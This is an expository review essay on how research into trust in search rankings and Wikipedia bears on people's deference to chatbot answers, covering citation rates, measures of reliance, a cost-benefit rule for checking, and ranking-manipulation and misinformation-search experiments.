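# What Trust in Search Engines and Encyclopedias Predicts About Deference to Chatbots

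## What deference is and how researchers measure it

Deference means accepting a claim because a source gave it, without examining the grounds for it, as when a patient defers to a doctor or a driver to a road sign. Researchers have studied deference to search engines and online encyclopedias for about two decades, and how people supervise automated equipment since at least the 1960s. People now ask chatbots, programs that use a language model to reply to what a user types, many of the questions they used to take to search engines and encyclopedias. How far the older findings apply to chatbots depends partly on what readers see when they get an answer.

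### One question, three sources

Suppose a traveller wants to know which electric plug fits a wall socket in Brazil.

A search engine such as Google uses software to choose and rank pages, but the words on each page come from whoever runs the site, such as a travel blogger, a shop that sells adapters or a government office. The traveller sees a list of titles, addresses and short extracts, and can open several pages to compare them, but can't see the formula that ranked them.

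On Wikipedia, volunteer editors choose the sources and write the text. Footnotes lead to the sources, and a public edit history records who changed what. The traveller can't easily tell what the editors left out. Still, everyone who opens the article at the same time reads the same words, and a reader who spots a mistake can correct it for later readers.

A chatbot uses a language model to write new text for each user. Google also shows such text on some of its results pages, under the name AI Overview, and "AI answer" here covers both. Sometimes the model answers only from its training, which leaves the user no source page to open, and sometimes it searches the web first. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. ChatGPT searched the web in about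 6% of its exchanges, though the share grew over time. On the same 1,000 prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

When a chatbot searches, it first turns the prompt, and often earlier parts of the conversation, into a few short queries. It reads the results and may then write narrower queries using terms from them. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT sent about three queries per prompt and got back about 43 page addresses. The chatbot then writes the answer and links to some of the pages. ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the addresses it had retrieved, Claude 19.9%, DeepSeek 34.1% and Grok 1.8%.

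A low citation rate isn't necessarily a problem, since a chatbot with 43 search results doesn't need all of them, but the uncited pages may be the ones that matter. Amani and colleagues split the answers into single claims and had language models judge whether the retrieved pages supported each one (human annotators agreed with 93% of a sample of these judgements). For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims, depending on the platform and setting, had support only in pages that the chatbot retrieved but didn't cite. At least another 15% to 20% had no support in any retrieved page. The traveller could therefore open every link under the answer and still not find support for the sentence about Brazilian sockets. Claims with no support in any retrieved page were also the least accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, they averaged 2.84 on a five-point scale of factuality, compared with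 3.47 for claims that the attached citation supported.

### Trust, reliance and checking

Trust is a person's attitude about how reliable a source is, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is the behaviour of using a source's answer as one's own. Checking, or verification, is any act that tests the answer against something else, such as opening a cited page or running a second search.

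A person can show one of the three without the others. The traveller may have a low opinion of chatbots and buy the adapter anyway because the airport shop is about to close. A colleague who thinks highly of chatbots may still look the answer up because the equipment in the suitcase is expensive. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that trust shapes the intention to rely on a system, but that people also rely on systems to save time or cut their workload, so the relation between trust and reliance is not linear. A survey that finds falling trust in AI answers therefore does not show whether people use them less.

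The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how often a person's final answer agrees with the system's, but this count includes cases where the person would have given the same answer unaided. A better design asks people for their own answer first, then shows them the advice and lets them revise. Researchers can then compute a switch fraction, the share of cases in which people drop their first answer for the system's. For numerical questions, they compute the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, sees the advice 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

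These numbers don't measure whether participants checked the chatbot's answer. A participant who switches to that answer after reading two independent pages counts the same as one who switches because the reply sounded confident, though only the second deferred. Click records show that someone opened a cited page, but not whether they read it or changed their mind. They also miss the traveller who checks by asking a Brazilian friend. This is why Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking source clicks and follow-up questions alongside reliance in studies of information seeking.

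Deference to AI answers is also harder to measure because a reader can accept only part of an answer. The traveller may accept the plug type given in the reply but ignore the voltage. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that in the few studies that measured reliance on language models, participants mostly judged whether factual statements were true or false. These judgements are easy to score, but they don't closely resemble how people use a chatbot at home.

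### Right and wrong answers, accepted and rejected

Once an experimenter knows which answers are right, every decision falls into one of four cells. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, set them out in much this way:

| | Reader accepts the answer | Reader rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
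| **Answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Discernment is the difference between how often a person accepts right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. A person who accepts 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones has a discernment of 5 percentage points, close to the zero they would score by accepting every answer.

Overreliance alone can be a misleading measure of success. If a stern warning on every answer lowered that same reader's acceptance to 75% for right answers and 70% for wrong ones, overreliance would drop by 20 points, but discernment would still be 5. If 95 of every 100 answers were right, the reader would accept one fewer wrong answer and 19 fewer right ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which "cognitive forcing", such as making people wait before seeing an AI system's explanation, similarly reduced reliance on both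 wrong and correct predictions.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a deeper objection to judging people by these cells. It argues that scoring by outcome can produce contradictions. In an invented example, an AI system answers 75 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person working alone answers 60 correctly. With the system's help, the person gets 70 right, accepting 20 of its 25 wrong answers and rejecting 10 of its 75 right ones. By the table, the main fault is overreliance, which accounts for 20 of the 30 errors. Yet the person would have scored 75 by accepting every answer.

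Guo and colleagues propose a different measure. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI system's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. They compare this with the level of an ideal decision-maker, who has the same information and knows how likely each recommendation is to be right. The payoff the person loses relative to this ideal has two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too seldom overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions, even if the overall frequency is right, and is closely related to poor discernment. Guo and colleagues measure both in units of payoff because distance from the ideal reliance level is meaningless when the person and the system are equally useless, since every level then does equally badly.

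Their framework assumes that people have their own prediction before they see the advice. A traveller who knows nothing about Brazilian sockets has no such prediction, and in practice must decide whether to spend a few minutes checking the advice.

### When checking pays

Four quantities settle that decision in a simple model. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check reveals the error if there is one, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of checking. Checking pays when

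*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average.

This reasoning dates back to at least the 1960s. Carbonell (1966), in *A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling*, treated the instruments in a jet cockpit as competing for the pilot's attention, and measured the urgency of looking at each one by the risk of not looking. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, calculated how long the supervisor of a process should wait between looks to get the greatest benefit. In a related calculation, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, combined misses and false alarms with the prior probability of failure and the consequences of each mistake to decide whether a human or a machine should watch for faults.

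*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical analysis of chains of AI agents that pass work to one another, contains an inequality that closely matches this one. In its model, a more thorough check is worthwhile if the extra cost is less than the product of three quantities: the loss from an error, the chance that the only error is one inherited from the input, and the gain in detection. This becomes the rule above if the alternative is no check and the agent adds no errors of its own.

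In five studies with 731 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether people behave as if they weigh such things. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. Overreliance varied with the effort of checking and the reward for a correct answer, whereas earlier researchers had often attributed it to cognitive bias. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze alone, but made no difference when the maze was easy. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it further, as did a larger payment for correct answers. In the terms of the rule, people checked more when *c* fell relative to the alternatives or *L* rose. This is good evidence that checking changes in the direction the rule predicts, but it doesn't show that people find the optimum. Unlike a sentence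 about wall sockets, a maze also puts everything needed for a check on the screen.

People can also check more often than is optimal. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, charged participants for each look at a changing signal and compared their choices with the best strategy. They tended to avoid long gaps between looks, even when long gaps were optimal.

Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong (*p* = 0.05), and that a check takes three minutes (*c* = 3) and catches four errors in five (*d* = 0.8). For the ordinary traveller, a wrong answer means an hour spent looking for another adapter, so *L* = 60 minutes. A check then saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes on average, which is less than the three minutes it takes, so it isn't worth the time.

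If the traveller is instead a sound engineer whose equipment won't work for a ten-hour working day, *L* is 600 minutes, and the same 3-minute check saves 24 minutes on average. The check saves more time than it takes, on average, when *L* is over 75 minutes.

So far every answer has looked alike. Now suppose the chatbot sometimes hedges, or signals doubt with wording such as "I'm not sure, but", and that it does so in 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong and 950 are right. The chatbot hedges on 30 of the wrong answers and 95 of the right ones, so 24% of hedged answers are wrong (30 of 125), compared with about 2.3% of unhedged answers (20 of 875).

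For the ordinary traveller, with *L* back at 60, checking a hedged answer saves 11.5 minutes on average and checking an unhedged one saves 1.1. A check takes three minutes, so only the hedged answers are worth checking. Checking all 125 of them takes 375 minutes and prevents 24 errors that would have wasted 1,440 minutes, whereas checking all 1,000 answers would take 600 minutes more than it saved. Most hedged answers are still right, so a reader who discarded them all would lose 95 right answers to avoid 30 wrong ones.

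The hedge is useful only within a range of stakes. If a wrong answer wastes less than about 16 minutes, even hedged answers aren't worth checking. If it wastes more than about 164 minutes, every answer is worth checking, and the sound engineer should ignore the hedge and look everything up. The hedge must also help distinguish wrong answers from right ones. If it appeared on 30% of both, the chance of error would be 5% with or without it, and a traveller who checked the hedged answers would spend 3 minutes on each to save 2.4 on average. The same holds for any other signal, including a citation or a confidence score.

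Real readers don't know *p* and may guess it badly. Checking can also lead a reader to a poor page and make them abandon a correct answer. If the chatbot retrieved the supporting page but never cited it, *d* falls for readers who only follow the links, and *c* rises for those who search elsewhere. Someone other than the person who saves the three minutes may also bear the loss, as when a doctor skips the check and a patient takes the wrong dose.

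Even so, the arithmetic matters when interpreting usage logs, which show that people seldom open the pages that AI answers cite. Rare checking alone doesn't prove overreliance, because the logs don't record how many of the unchecked answers were wrong. A reader who checks exactly as often as the rule recommends will still accept some wrong answers.

Automation researchers have already run into this problem. Some blamed poor monitoring of reliable automated aids on complacency, a concept close to automation bias, which means using an aid's output in place of one's own search for information. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation and applied the result to data from earlier experiments. The monitoring of participants with constantly reliable automation did carry a higher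 penalty than that of the others, but it grew more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with complacency.

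## Experiments on trust in search rankings

People click the first result on a search page far more often than any other. This could happen without deference, because search engines try to put the best page first, and a reader who judged every result on its merits would mostly click the top one too. To separate the effect of rank from that of relevance, researchers secretly change the order of the results and watch what people do. Readers who still click the top link after a less relevant page has been moved there show position bias, the tendency to choose a result because of its high rank.

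### Moving the best result

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues asked students at Cornell University to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic, by typing their own queries into Google. A proxy server between the students' browsers and Google removed the advertisements from each results page and, for some students, changed the order of the results. The proxy also recorded the students' clicks, and an eye tracker recorded which results they looked at. Separate judges later ranked the same results by how promising they looked.

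In the first phase, 34 students (29 with usable eye-tracking data) saw results in Google's own order. They looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first much more. Either the first result was usually better or the students trusted the ranking. The second phase tested these explanations with 22 new students (16 with usable eye-tracking data). One group saw the normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page reversed. When asked afterwards, none of the students said they had suspected any manipulation.

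The most telling cases are those in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two links. In the normal order, students clicked the link the judges preferred 19 times out of 20 when it came first, but only 2 times out of 7 when it came second. On the swapped pages, Google's original first result usually came second. When the judges also preferred the second link on those pages, students still clicked the one above it 10 times out of 17. This can't be explained by Google being right where the judges disagreed with it. The numbers are small, and several clicks came from the same person, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

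On reversed pages, the students looked at more results, and the average rank of the links they clicked moved from 2.66 to 4.03, so they weren't following the ranking blindly. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, used the same three orderings and found that students with the worse ranking scrutinized the results more but still succeeded less often. The two papers share several authors and a design, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

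### Looking and clicking

A low-ranked page can lose clicks because people never see it, or because they see it and pass it over. Guan and Cutrell tried to separate these explanations in *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank* (2007) by moving the best result to different positions on a page from Microsoft's search engine. Their 18 participants clicked it 84% of the time when it came first and 11% when it came eighth.

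Part of the drop occurred because participants didn't look at the best result. When they had to find a fact and that result was ranked eighth, only 4 of the 18 looked at it, and nobody clicked it. But when it was ranked fourth, 16 looked at it and only 3 clicked it. Participants did better when they had to find a particular website, probably because they could recognise its name in the list.

These clicks should not all be counted as deference. Participants kept searching until they found the target, and clicking the top link took a few seconds, so some may have opened it to check whether it was any good.

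In 2018, eleven years after Pan and colleagues, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, reported a repeat of the experiment with 25 German students. The students again worked harder on reversed pages, spending 37.6 seconds on them compared with 16.5 seconds on normal ones. Position influenced where they looked more than relevance did. Unlike in the earlier study, relevance influenced their clicks far more than position did, although position still mattered. When the best result was at the bottom of the page, about half of the first clicks went to it.

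Schultheiß and colleagues suggest that people may have become better at searching, but they also note that most of their participants studied library and information management or a related subject. It may matter as much that these students rated the relevance of each result themselves after finishing the task, while the Cornell experiments used outside judges. Someone who has just found the answer on a page is likely to rate its extract as relevant, which would make relevance look more important than it was when they clicked. Outside judges avoid this problem but may not share the searcher's idea of relevance.

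### Trust or saved effort

Joachims and colleagues attributed the bias towards clicking the top result to trust in the search engine. Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, favoured "satisficing", which means stopping at the first option that seems good enough. They gave 30 science students in Dublin a simulated Google and reversed the order of results in some of the lists. The top result drew 70% of first clicks when it was the most relevant page and 41% when it was the least relevant. They also cite earlier work that found the same bias in plain text lists, where trust in a search engine could not explain it.

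*Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) later reported that people clicked higher-ranked results more often but didn't rate them as more trustworthy. By contrast, *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025) describes trust in rank as a learned habit. Because most searches are for simple facts and the correct answer is nearly always at the top, people learn to trust the top result, and they carry that habit over to open questions such as which guitar brand is best. Both accounts could be true, since a reader who has learned that the top result is usually fine has a good reason to stop there.

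If position works partly as a visible cue, a layout that hides the ranking should weaken its effect. Kammerer and Gerjets (2014), in *The Role of Search Result Position and Source Trustworthiness*, tested this with 80 German university students. The students advised a fictitious friend with Bechterew's disease, a chronic inflammation of the spine, about two treatments. For each treatment they had four minutes and nine search results, which ranged from official institutions to companies and forum posts. Other students had already ranked the results by trustworthiness. Half the participants saw the most trustworthy results first, and half saw them last.

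In an ordinary list, students opened an average of 2.53 of the three most trustworthy results when these were at the top, but only 1.53 when they were at the bottom. In the second case, they also listed fewer arguments from those pages afterwards (4.00 compared with 5.85). Showing the same results in the same two orders in a three-by-three grid nearly removed the effect of position. The averages were then 2.35 and 2.28 for pages opened, and 5.55 and 5.40 for arguments.

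With 20 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect of order in the grid. The students also didn't know that the grid had an order. Kammerer and Gerjets expect the benefit to shrink if people learn that the best results start in the top left corner, so they advise designers not to tell them. That advice is odd if search engines should be transparent, but it fits the finding that readers looked at the source when they had no rank to follow.

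### Biased rankings and voting preferences

People can open a page without believing it. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five randomised experiments that measured changes of opinion among 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates in an election and said whom they would vote for. They then researched the candidates on a mock search engine and stated their preference again. Everyone could open the same pages, but some participants saw pages that favoured one candidate listed first, while others saw pages that favoured a rival first.

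Biased search rankings shifted people's preferences between candidates by 20% or more, and by much more in some demographic groups. These percentages are relative, so if 50 of 100 people favour a candidate before searching and 60 do afterwards, the shift is 20%. When Epstein and Robertson hid the bias by placing a page that favoured the other candidate among the top results, participants showed no awareness of the manipulation.

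Warnings reduced the effect of biased rankings but did not eliminate it. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment as part of a study with 3,600 participants in 39 countries and found a shift of 39.0% without a warning. An alert that the ranking was biased cut the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed alert cut it to 13.8%. Only alternating the pages for each candidate removed it. Alerts and alternation both require someone to know which candidate each page favors.

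Noticing the bias without an alert doesn't seem to have the same benefit. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024) reports that in one of the 2015 experiments, the 8.6% of participants who recognised the bias shifted their opinions even further than the rest. This doesn't show that awareness caused the larger shift, because the people who noticed may have read the top pages more closely or differed from the others in some other way. The alerts are better evidence of the effect of awareness because the researchers decided who saw them.

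There are good reasons to doubt that a real search engine could move an electorate this far. Most of the American participants were judging candidates in an Australian election, about whom they knew almost nothing, and the mock search engine was close to their only source. Real voters also see advertisements, hear from friends and have party loyalties. The fifth experiment partly addressed this objection by recruiting voters in India during the 2014 parliamentary election, but it still used a mock search engine and measured stated preferences rather than votes. The experiments are strong evidence that the order of results can influence people who have little other information, but they are a poor basis for predicting how many votes would change.

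### One answer above the list

Google's featured snippets, short extracts in a box above the ranked results, are the nearest precedent for an AI answer because the reader gets one reply before choosing any page. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022) reports an experiment that added such a box to a biased list of results about election candidates. Of the 421 participants, 213 saw the box and 208 saw only the list.

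The box reduced the average number of results people opened by 21%, from 4.25 to 3.35. Voting preferences shifted by 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that the box made the bias more persuasive.

The list below the box was also biased, so participants who skipped it missed little that could have corrected them. A more revealing experiment would put a wrong answer above a list of good pages. Readers who stopped at the box would then miss the evidence against the answer, and the same 21% drop in clicks could do much more harm.

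### When searching makes things worse

Searching online is one of the most common ways to check a claim, and media literacy guides often recommend it. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested this advice in five experiments. American participants judged whether popular news articles were true, with or without encouragement to search online first. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the right answer.

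In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles. It also tended to raise belief in true ones, so the effect on discernment varied. The last column below shows the change for true articles minus the change for false ones.

| Experiment | False articles rated true (points) | True articles rated true (points) | Change in discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
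| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. As 2, three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. As 2, new articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. Separate groups, with browser records | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

Searching seems to have made people more likely to believe whatever they were checking, and it did not consistently help them tell true from false. However, the changes for true articles in experiments 2 and 4 could be due to chance, and the differences in the last column are rough. In experiment 2, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rejected a false article changed their verdict to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly accepted one changed theirs to false.

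The fifth experiment suggests why. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and the top ten Google results. Belief in false articles rose among those whose results included a substantial share of unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. Aslett and colleagues link this to "data voids", topics on which a search engine has little credible material to return. The researchers didn't assign people to reliable or unreliable results, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

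The wording of the query mattered too. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For one article that warned of an "engineered famine", searches that included "engineered" before "famine" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while those with "famine" alone never did. A reader who used the article's own phrase was likely to find other pages that repeated its story.

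Searching doesn't always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023), 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after looking for information online, and their average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9 on a five-point scale. Whether a search helps probably depends on what good material exists and whether the reader's query finds it. The experiments by Aslett and colleagues also suggest that checking can persuade someone that a false claim is true, a risk that the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile leaves out.

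### Real stakes and long use

Most of these experiments gave participants little reason to care about a mistake. In Kammerer and Gerjets's study, for example, participants did not have to undergo the treatment they recommended. Kammerer and Gerjets expect people with a personal stake and more knowledge of the topic to evaluate results more carefully, perhaps enough to remove the effect of order.

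The experiments were also short. The Cornell students had learned to trust rankings that were usually good, and a single session with reversed results gave them little chance to unlearn that habit. If the rankings had stayed bad for months, the students might have trusted them less or changed search engines. However, *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (2025) reports that repeated exposure to content with the same bias can produce increasingly large shifts in opinion.

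In *How Does Ranking Affect User Choice in Online Search?*, Glick, Richards and colleagues used website traffic data to separate the effect of rank from that of relevance, and found that rank strongly affected clicks outside the laboratory too. These users had their own reasons for searching, but traffic data can't show whether they believed what they read or how it harmed them if the page was wrong.

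## How readers rely on encyclopedias

An encyclopedia gives readers one article on each topic, rather than the ten or so links on a search page. About 80% of Wikipedia's references include a link to the source, so readers can often check a sentence in a click or two. Wikipedia has data on how often they do.

### How often readers open the sources

*Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) tracked how readers interacted with citations on the English Wikipedia for four weeks in March and April 2019. Readers clicked a reference on 0.29% of page views, with rates of 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on mobile devices. Of the 24 million web addresses that the articles cited, 93% got no clicks.

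Click counts leave out a quicker way to check a source. On a desktop computer, a reader can hold the cursor over a footnote number to see a small box describing the source, which may be enough to tell a newspaper from a blog. Readers did this on 1.4% of page views.

Many readers click a link on Wikipedia to reach another site, not to check the article. In *On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web*, Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2021) used the same records to count 43 million clicks to outside sites in the month. When an article linked to its subject's official website, such as a company's home page, readers clicked that link on 2.47% of views on average, compared with 0.03% for the average reference link. (The earlier figure of 0.29% is higher because it counts a click on any reference in the article.) Many people had come from a search engine and went through Wikipedia to get to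 the site they wanted.

Readers clicked references more often on short articles and on those that software rated as low in quality. But short articles also cover different topics and attract fewer readers. To account for this, Piccardi and colleagues used each article's topic, popularity and number of citations to estimate how likely it was to be long, then paired long articles with short ones that had nearly the same estimate. Across 683,000 pairs, the average click rate was 0.68% for short articles and 0.27% for long ones. When they paired good and poor articles of similar length, the poor ones got more clicks. They also compared earlier and later versions of 120,000 articles that had grown over about six months, and click rates were lower for the longer versions.

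Piccardi and colleagues conclude that people open sources when the article lacks what they want. But readers may simply come across references more easily when a short article has as many as a long one, because they are closer together. The second comparison counts against this explanation, because its paired articles were similar in both length and number of citations. Readers may also open the sources of a poor article because they doubt it, and none of the three comparisons rules that out.

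Readers were more likely to click references about births, deaths and marriages, and less likely to click those about awards and career moves, which suggests curiosity more than doubt. Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge that the logs don't record why anyone clicked. If curiosity is the reason, as they suggest, even the 0.29% click rate overstates how often readers use references to check an article.

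Wikipedia readers do not clearly check sources more often in medical articles, where a mistake could damage their health, than in other articles. *Reader engagement with medical content on Wikipedia* (Maggio, Steinberg and colleagues, 2020) compared medical articles with the rest of the site. On desktop computers, readers held the cursor over a link once every 43 page views in medical articles and once every 93 elsewhere, but they clicked through to outside sites about equally often (once every 110 and 107 views). On mobile devices, readers of medical articles clicked through less than half as often as other readers. Medical articles with outside links also have about two and a half times as many of them as other articles do, so readers may hover more because there are more footnotes rather than because they are more cautious.

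### Judges and chemists

Click records don't show whether people act on what they read. To test this, researchers in two field experiments added new articles to Wikipedia and looked for their influence on professionals' work.

Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, had law students and academics write articles about 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions. The researchers put a random half of the articles on Wikipedia in 2019 and 2020 and kept the other half offline. Irish judges must follow and cite the Supreme Court's earlier decisions, so the researchers could count how often judges cited each case.

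Cases given a Wikipedia article were cited 23% more, although an increase of this size could be due to chance. The effect was much clearer in the High Court, where citations rose by 66%. The study found no effect in the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court. The High Court hears witnesses as well as legal argument, and had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, against one for every 26 in the higher courts. Thompson and colleagues suggest that time pressure pushes lawyers and judges towards Wikipedia. That is plausible, but they randomised which cases got articles, not the courts' workloads, so some other difference between the courts could be responsible.

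A judge who finds a precedent on Wikipedia and then reads the full decision hasn't deferred to Wikipedia. To see whether people also used the articles' content, Thompson and colleagues compared the wording of later judgments with both the published and the unpublished articles. The wording of the judgments became more similar to that of the published articles, even when the comparison left out direct quotations from the cases. The statistical evidence is weaker than for the High Court citations, but it suggests that someone was using the articles' own explanations.

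It is less clear who used Wikipedia. Judges cited the cases more often in support of their decisions, but not more often as precedents that didn't apply. Thompson and colleagues take this as a sign that judges or their staff used Wikipedia, since lawyers on both sides would have raised both kinds of citation. However, the average case had only 0.42 citations of the second kind, compared with 3.0 of the first, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an increase in the second kind.

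Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, ran a similar experiment on scientists. Doctoral students wrote 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't cover, and the researchers uploaded half of them in January 2015. The wording of journal articles published three to nine months later had moved towards that of the uploaded articles, by about one in every 830 meaningful words. The change appeared in introductions, results and conclusions, but not clearly in descriptions of methods. Chemists may therefore have used Wikipedia to explain their experiments but not to design them, although most would have planned their experiments before the articles appeared. A second round, on econometrics, attracted too few readers to be informative.

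Scientists rarely admit to this kind of reliance. Thompson and Hanley mention an earlier count in which only 0.01% of scientific articles cited Wikipedia directly. Both experiments found signs of reliance among people who could check what they read and had more authoritative sources available. Neither shows that professionals accepted false claims, because people trained in the subject wrote the Wikipedia articles.

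### What readers notice

*Trust in Online Information* (Lucassen, 2013) describes an experiment on whether readers notice mistakes. Lucassen and Jan Maarten Schraagen had 657 Dutch and Belgian internet users each read one of three Wikipedia articles about car engines, either in the original or in a version with false statements. One false statement, for example, was that V-shaped engines take up more space than other designs, when they take up less. Lucassen and Schraagen counted people who worked in the car industry or had cars as a hobby as experts, and everyone else as novices. After reading, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the information.

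| Version of the article | Experts who trusted it | Novices who trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.2% | 69.8% |
| Errors in 25% of the concepts | 79.3% | 59.5% |
| Errors in 50% of the concepts | 71.3% | 69.0% |
| Errors in 50% of the concepts and in the definition | 64.6% | 72.7% |

Experts trusted the original more than the worst version by 17.6 percentage points, a rough measure of their discernment. Novices trusted the original 2.9 points less, though their answers varied no more than chance would explain. The errors weren't especially subtle, since two garage owners who saw the true and false statements side by side picked correctly 92.3% of the time.

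The reasons people gave help explain the gap. Among experts, 38.2% based their judgement mainly on the content, compared with 6.7% of novices. Novices more often mentioned surface features, such as the quality of the writing or the number of references (47.9%), or the fact that the article came from Wikipedia (33.7%). In a later study in the same thesis, *Topic familiarity and information skills in online credibility evaluation*, school and university students thought aloud as they judged articles, and they too concentrated on content when they knew the topic.

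The experiment's results don't quite justify Lucassen's view, reported in the University of Twente's press summary *Blind faith in Wikipedia*, that people usually believe Wikipedia blindly. Participants saw a picture of the article with no working links, and didn't know beforehand that they would have to judge its accuracy. Someone who trusted an article overall may still have doubted a sentence in it. About 30% of novices also distrusted the original article, which is closer to underreliance than to blind faith.

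Some of that distrust is directed at Wikipedia's name. In *The influence of source cues and topic familiarity on credibility evaluation*, Lucassen and Schraagen showed people Wikipedia articles with and without the site's usual layout. According to *The Wikipedia paradox* (2013), a summary of Lucassen's doctoral research, readers trusted a poorly written article less when it looked like Wikipedia than when it had a different layout. People with a negative view of Wikipedia were also worse at telling whether a particular article was trustworthy.

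Flanagin and Metzger surveyed 2,747 Americans aged 11 to 18 for *The Perceived Credibility of Online Encyclopedias Among Children*. The children found Wikipedia fairly credible but knew that anonymous amateurs could make mistakes. When the researchers placed the same Wikipedia text on pages from different encyclopedias, the children judged it by the label, finding it least believable on a Wikipedia page and most believable on a page from Encyclopædia Britannica. Researchers have since used this method to compare encyclopedias with chatbots.

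### How accurate Wikipedia is

The children's preference for Britannica had some basis. In 2005 the journal *Nature* had reviewers compare 42 science articles each from Wikipedia and Britannica. They found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia, about four per article, and 123 in Britannica, about three per article. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia.

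Britannica's editors disputed the method, and *Nature*'s editors defended it. A flaw that affected both encyclopedias equally would make the error counts unreliable but not the comparison between them. To overturn the comparison, Britannica would have had to show that the method favoured Wikipedia, and there is little reason to think it did. A more important limit is that the comparison covered only science, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of articles on politicians or companies.

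An article with four mistakes can still be reliable for a reader who looks up a single fact. If the article makes 100 statements, that reader has about a 4% chance of getting a wrong answer. At that rate, it is reasonable not to check the fact elsewhere when a mistake would do little harm.

Medical articles are a harder case. McGill University's *Can you trust Dr. Wikipedia* contrasts two studies, each of 100 randomly chosen drugs. The earlier one found excellent accuracy and fairly complete coverage. The later one, from 2023, looked only at chemotherapy drugs and rated nearly two-thirds of the articles as poor because they left out basic information, such as when a patient shouldn't take the drug. The McGill piece attributes the disagreement to the choice of drugs and to what researchers expect from an encyclopedia, not to a decline in Wikipedia. But a missing warning can be as dangerous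 to a patient as a false statement, and a novice is unlikely to notice the omission.

References can also misrepresent their sources. Areia, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Research citations building trust in Wikipedia*, asked researchers whether a Wikipedia citation of their own work accurately represented it. The average answer was 7.65 on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers are best placed to judge how their own work is represented, but only 750 of the 21,854 who received the survey completed it, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

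### Checks by other people

A reader who never opens a reference can still benefit from someone who does, because one correction to the shared text reaches all later readers. The public edit history also helps editors find and undo bad changes. Thompson and Hanley counted about 30 million edits a year.

Checking a claim is more worthwhile when a correction also helps later readers. For the traveller in the earlier example, a three-minute check saved only 2.4 minutes on average, so it wasn't worth the time. Suppose the same claim appears on Wikipedia with the same chance of error, and 100 later readers would each lose an hour if it were wrong. If the traveller corrects any error the check reveals, the check saves those readers an average of 240 minutes in total. The traveller gets none of that time back, so this kind of correction depends on people who are willing to check for strangers.

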